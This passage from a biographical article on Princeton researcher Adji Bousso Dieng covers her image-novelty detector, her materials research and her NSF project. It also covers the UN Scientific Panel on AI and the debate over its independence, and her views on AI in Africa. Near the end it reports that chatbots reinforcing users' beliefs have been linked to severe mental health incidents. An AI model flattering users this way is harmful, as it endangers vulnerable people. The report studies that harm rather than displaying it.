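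$$\Delta_c(x) = \log \mathrm{VS}_2(X_c \text{ with } x \text{ added}) - \log \mathrm{VS}_2(X_c).$$

They then combined the values for the most likely categories, giving more weight to those the classifier rated more likely. To make the method fast, they kept only the largest eigenvalue for each category. In practice, a picture's novelty depends on how far its features depart from the main direction shared by that category, and the method uses little of the full Vendi Score.

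In the main test, Pasarkar and Dieng compared their detector with 11 others, using three classifiers trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and five sets of unfamiliar pictures. They set each detector to accept 95% of the familiar pictures and measured the share of unfamiliar ones it also accepted. Their detector accepted 39.0% on average and the best rival 45.1%, a relative reduction of 13%. On one of the classifiers, their detector took 0.78 milliseconds per picture, compared with 64.66 for that rival. It worked just as well when they calculated the category statistics from 1% of the training pictures, which helps when the full data are too large to store.

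Two rivals did better than the new method on ResNet-50, one of the three classifiers, and the new method missed 76% of the images in the hardest set. Pasarkar and Dieng used random-noise images to help choose its settings, and these may not resemble the images a system receives in use. They advised against relying on any such detector as a complete safeguard.

### Materials and "investigative intelligence"

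Much of the group's scientific work concerns metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), sponge-like materials made of metal ions joined by organic molecules. MOFs could capture carbon dioxide or store energy, but there are trillions of possible combinations. In 2024 Nguyen and Dieng, with Tsung-Wei Liu and Diego Gómez-Gualdrón, a chemical engineer at the Colorado School of Mines, applied the Vendi Score to the search for useful ones. Their program factored in how much each candidate would add to the diversity of those already examined, which made it less likely to test one near-copy after another.

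Many promising candidates are impossible to make. Gómez-Gualdrón had found that a MOF is stable enough to make if its free energy is below 4.4 kilojoules per mole. Molecular simulations take from seven hours to more than two days to calculate the free energy of one structure. Princeton Engineering's *New tool narrows the search for ideal material structures* describes a faster method that Dieng, Rubungo, Gómez-Gualdrón and Fernando Fajardo-Rojas published in December 2025. They wrote the physical and chemical features of a million MOFs as sequences and trained a language model to predict free energy from them. The model makes predictions in seconds, and they were accurate 97% of the time on about 65,000 materials with known values.

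This tool predicts a property and does not measure diversity, but it addresses a related problem, since varied candidates are of little use if nobody can make them. The 97% figure refers to agreement with known free energies, not a success rate in the laboratory. The team was working on sequences that require less computation and on a search function for stable MOFs.

In June 2026, Princeton University announced that Dieng had won a CAREER Award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science outside medicine. The programme supports early-career academics who show promise in both research and teaching. Her award is worth $500,000 over five years. The grant record reproduced in OpenGrants' *CAREER* lists $330,208, with an end date of April 2031. The lower figure is very probably only what the NSF has committed so far, since Princeton Engineering's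 *Five engineering faculty members receive NSF CAREER awards* puts the minimum award at $400,000.

The project is titled "Foundations of investigative intelligence". Dieng uses "investigative intelligence" to mean AI that actively looks for what is new and rare. Current systems tend to return variations on what people already know, which she calls mode collapse, extending the term well beyond GANs. A generative model may keep proposing familiar molecules, a simulation may explore only a few of a molecule's possible shapes, and a language model that searches the scientific literature may repeatedly return the same answer. These failures have different causes, and the project is partly a bet that one kind of mathematics can address them all.

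According to the abstract, Dieng plans to develop new entropy measures that combine the similarity of items with their usefulness, which would prevent random noise from scoring well. She and Nguyen had already published a quality-weighted version of the Vendi Score in 2024. She also plans to make the new measures differentiable, so that an algorithm can calculate which small changes would improve its score. Dieng intends to use them to detect redundancy, memorisation, novelty and rarity in data, and then to build them into programs that generate candidates, run simulations, choose experiments and search the literature. The project will release its tools as open source.

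## Honours, the UN panel and public positions (2022–2026)

Dieng received five honours between joining Princeton and receiving the NSF award in June 2026. She joined the UN Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, and in April she gave her views on AI and Africa in an interview with the French broadcaster RFI.

### Awards, a fellowship and a press list

In July 2022 the American Statistical Association's biometrics and mental health statistics sections announced that Dieng had won the Annie T. Randall Innovator Award. They cited her statistical methods for AI and her work with The Africa I Know, according to Amstat News' *Adji Bousso Dieng Wins 2022 Annie T. Randall Innovator Award* (2022). The award gives $2,000 each year to an early-career statistician, according to the American Statistical Association's *Annie T. Randall Innovator Award*, and Dieng was its second recipient. Randall was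 a Black statistician who made a career in government despite pervasive racial discrimination. Candidates submit a personal statement or a letter of nomination and do not need a degree.

The AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, by contrast, funds future research. On 8 November 2022 Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, named Dieng one of its first 15 fellows (Schmidt Futures, 2022). The programme asks researchers to imagine that AI has greatly benefited society by 2050, and to work on the problems that must be solved for that to happen. Fellows could receive up to $300,000 over two years, but the total budget was at most $4 million, so not all 15 could have received the full amount.

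Dieng's project was to design materials with tiny pores that take in and release chosen small molecules. Such materials might capture carbon dioxide or deliver small doses of a drug over a long period. She told Schmidt Sciences, which now hosts the programme, that existing AI methods did not suit materials science as they were, so she wanted to develop new ones. The fellowship's project page lists five papers. One describes a language model that predicts the properties of crystals from written descriptions, and another uses diversity to make molecular simulations explore more widely. A third reports the 2024 search for metal–organic frameworks that take up ammonia.

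In 2023 Columbia's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences gave Dieng its Outstanding Recent Alumni award, which is for people who graduated within the past 15 years and have excelled early in their careers. Columbia's statistics department ended its announcement by also congratulating her on a Dean's Award for Distinguished Achievement, but this is probably a mistake, since neither the announcement's headline nor Princeton's later lists of her honours include that award.

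The Africa Report put Dieng on its list of ten African scholars to watch in 2025. Princeton University's *Adji Bousso Dieng recognized by The Africa Report* (2025) announced this in January, and the US embassy in Dakar publicised it on X, according to SenePlus' *La Senegalaise Adji Bousso Dieng nommée parmi les 10 intellectuels à suivre*. The magazine publishes the list every year and does not limit it to scientists. According to The Africa Institute, the 2024 list included Naminata Diabate, a professor of comparative literature at Cornell. A press list is better evidence of Dieng's public profile than of how other specialists judge her research.

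Dieng's most recent honour before the UN appointment was a Special Prize at the 2025 Prix Galien Africa, which rewards advances in medicine and health technology. The jury announced the winners on 21 October, and Senegal's president, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, attended the ceremony in Dakar on 31 October. The prize recognised her "pioneering work in artificial intelligence and data science", according to Global Health EDCTP3's *Driving African health sovereignty earns Dr Makanga a special prize* (2025). The other Special Prize went to Michael Makanga, the Ugandan head of Global Health EDCTP3, which funds health research.

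The charter of the Prix Galien Afrique (2025) reserves the main awards for innovations already in use in Africa and excludes ideas and prototypes. The Special Prize is awarded at the discretion of the jury and an honorary committee, who look for someone who has applied science to the problems of poor or underserved populations. They may also consider whether a candidate is a young researcher or a woman in science. The charter allows one Special Prize a year, although the jury gave two in 2025. The main prize of 20 million CFA francs, about $35,000, went to La Ruche Health, a digital health company from Côte d'Ivoire. The report on the winners by MyJoyOnline (2025), a Ghanaian news site, mentioned no money for the two Special Prizes.

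After the ceremony, MyJoyOnline described Dieng as an associate professor and the first African woman to teach at Princeton. She was an assistant professor, and Princeton claims only that she was the first Black woman on its engineering faculty.

### The UN Scientific Panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to give governments a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel informs policy without prescribing it and has no power to make rules. It presents its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments meet researchers, companies and civil society.

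More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in an open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. Their term runs until 11 February 2029.

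About one applicant in 65 won a place. The UN assessed expertise first, then sought a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, with at most two members of any nationality. Dieng is the only member listed under Senegal. Another member, Aleksandra Korolova, who studies the effects of AI on society and is listed under Latvia, is also an assistant professor at Princeton, as Princeton University's *Two Computer Scientists Named to U.N. Panel on Artificial Intelligence* reported. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Dieng does not speak for Senegal or Princeton. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

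The panel launched its preliminary report in New York on 1 July 2026, less than four months after that meeting. A full report is due in 2027. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers subjects from the economy and the environment to child safety. It warns that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The members broadly agreed with the report, but not on every point, so none of its findings can be taken as Dieng's own view.

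### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned how the panel secures its independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the report names its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their gifts. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. The report also does not include declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but objected that outsiders could not check whether it was independent.

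Tucker and colleagues compared how three other bodies handle experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the AI panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a committee that could exclude members from work in which they had an interest.

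The UN does not appear to have replied publicly to the article. Its FAQ, written before the report came out, addresses some of the same points. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The critics want more than this, because members can disclose an interest to the UN without the public seeing it. The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives short biographies, which show that some members work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The biographies are no substitute for declarations, since Dieng's, for example, leaves out her former post at Google DeepMind, which Princeton included in its announcement. Tucker and colleagues did not single her out, and the omission does not suggest anything improper.

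The UN has a better answer on political interference. Tucker and colleagues said it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. According to the FAQ, the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the report states that the panel had full discretion over its contents. Who runs the secretariat is less settled. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel's scientific work kept firmly separate from the UN digital office, which has its own policy agenda. According to the FAQ, this office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN bodies, but does not direct the science.

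Part of the problem goes back to the panel's creation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how it would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members, Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

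Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report smoothed over disagreement among the panel's 40 members, although the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

### Should Africa build its own AI?

In the RFI interview, which Capital Ethiopia reprinted on 13 April 2026 as *AI is fuelling the ‘Digital Colonisation’ of Africa, warns UN Scientist*, Dieng argued that Africa must develop its own AI or remain dependent on others. A few companies control the technology's development, according to the article, and she said the most powerful systems are "trained mainly on Western data", which does not reflect the diversity of the world's people. She called for locally built systems and for African countries to work together on shared ones.

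The evidence for concentration is strong. The panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Her point about data also has good support, including the cultural errors that she, Kannen and colleagues had found in image generators. The panel acknowledged that developers train and optimise current models for very few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

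In June 2026, two months after the interview, a US export-control order forced the American company Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. Users in other countries who depended on the models had no say in the decision. A locally run system would have kept working unless it relied on one of those models.

Dieng applied the existing phrase "digital colonisation" to badly paid data labelling, in which people tag pictures or rate text so that companies can train their models. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, another Senegalese AI expert, gave a similar warning in UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024), but about foreign companies that use African data without involving local people. The two problems need different remedies, because better wages for labellers would leave the finished systems in foreign hands, and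 local control of data would not by itself raise anyone's pay.

The MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which studies entrepreneurship, considers it a strategic mistake to judge Africa by whether it builds AI models that rival the most advanced ones. It points to useful systems with narrower aims. A lending service in Tanzania has made more than 130,000 loans to farmers based on their mobile money records, so they don't need land or a formal job. Researchers at Makerere University in Uganda built their own software to diagnose malaria from blood smears almost as accurately as a specialist. Hospitals in eight African countries are working together on AI that interprets chest X-rays, without sharing raw patient data.

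Africa's limited infrastructure is a strong reason to start with projects of this size. The continent has less than 1% of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to an analysis by the Singapore university NTU (2024), which concluded that Africans could do little to change this quickly but could do much about who owns their data. Nigeria is training three million people in technical skills, 4% of them in AI and machine learning. Bosun Tijani, the country's digital economy minister, said in Africa Renewal's *Africa and Artificial Intelligence* that they would miss out unless Nigeria also built the infrastructure they need. The government is investing $2 billion in 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

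These objections apply to an early attempt to match the largest American and Chinese models. They are much weaker against Dieng's case for local systems, such as the malaria software. Her idea of a shared African system has a partial precedent in Southeast Asia, where Leslie Teo, another member of the UN panel, leads work on SEA-LION, an open-source language model for the region. But Singapore's national AI programme backs SEA-LION, and a pan-African project would need a backer to provide money and computing power.

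It would also need skilled people, many of whom leave, as Dieng did. In her 2023 interview with Schmidt Sciences, she said that when she finished school, Senegal had only two universities and strikes often disrupted teaching. She blamed this on governments' failure to invest in education. She wants African universities to become good and stable enough that students go abroad by choice. But she rejects the idea of a brain drain, because she thinks people can help solve a country's problems from anywhere if they know about the problems and feel responsible.

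Some careers support Dieng's argument. Tegawendé Bissyandé, who also sits on the UN panel, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a professor abroad can't fully replace one who teaches in the home country every week, and her argument depends on emigrants choosing to stay involved. Dieng discussed education again in *Racing to AI*, an episode of the podcast Global Health Unfiltered that also covered bias in AI, the need for investment in infrastructure and the use of AI on local problems.

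### Science and chatbots

Dieng's hopes for AI centre on science, and the panel's report gives encouraging examples. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over three million researchers use the results. Automated chemistry laboratories run by AI have found new materials more than ten times faster. These successes come largely from systems designed for particular scientific tasks, the kind of system Dieng wanted for materials science.

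She is more worried about everyday chatbots, and told RFI that people could become dependent on them. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. The panel also listed psychological dependency among the harms that governments should prevent. It reported that chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs have been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Those cases show that the harm can be grave, but not how many users become dependent, or whether chatbots cause the problems or mostly attract people who are already unwell.
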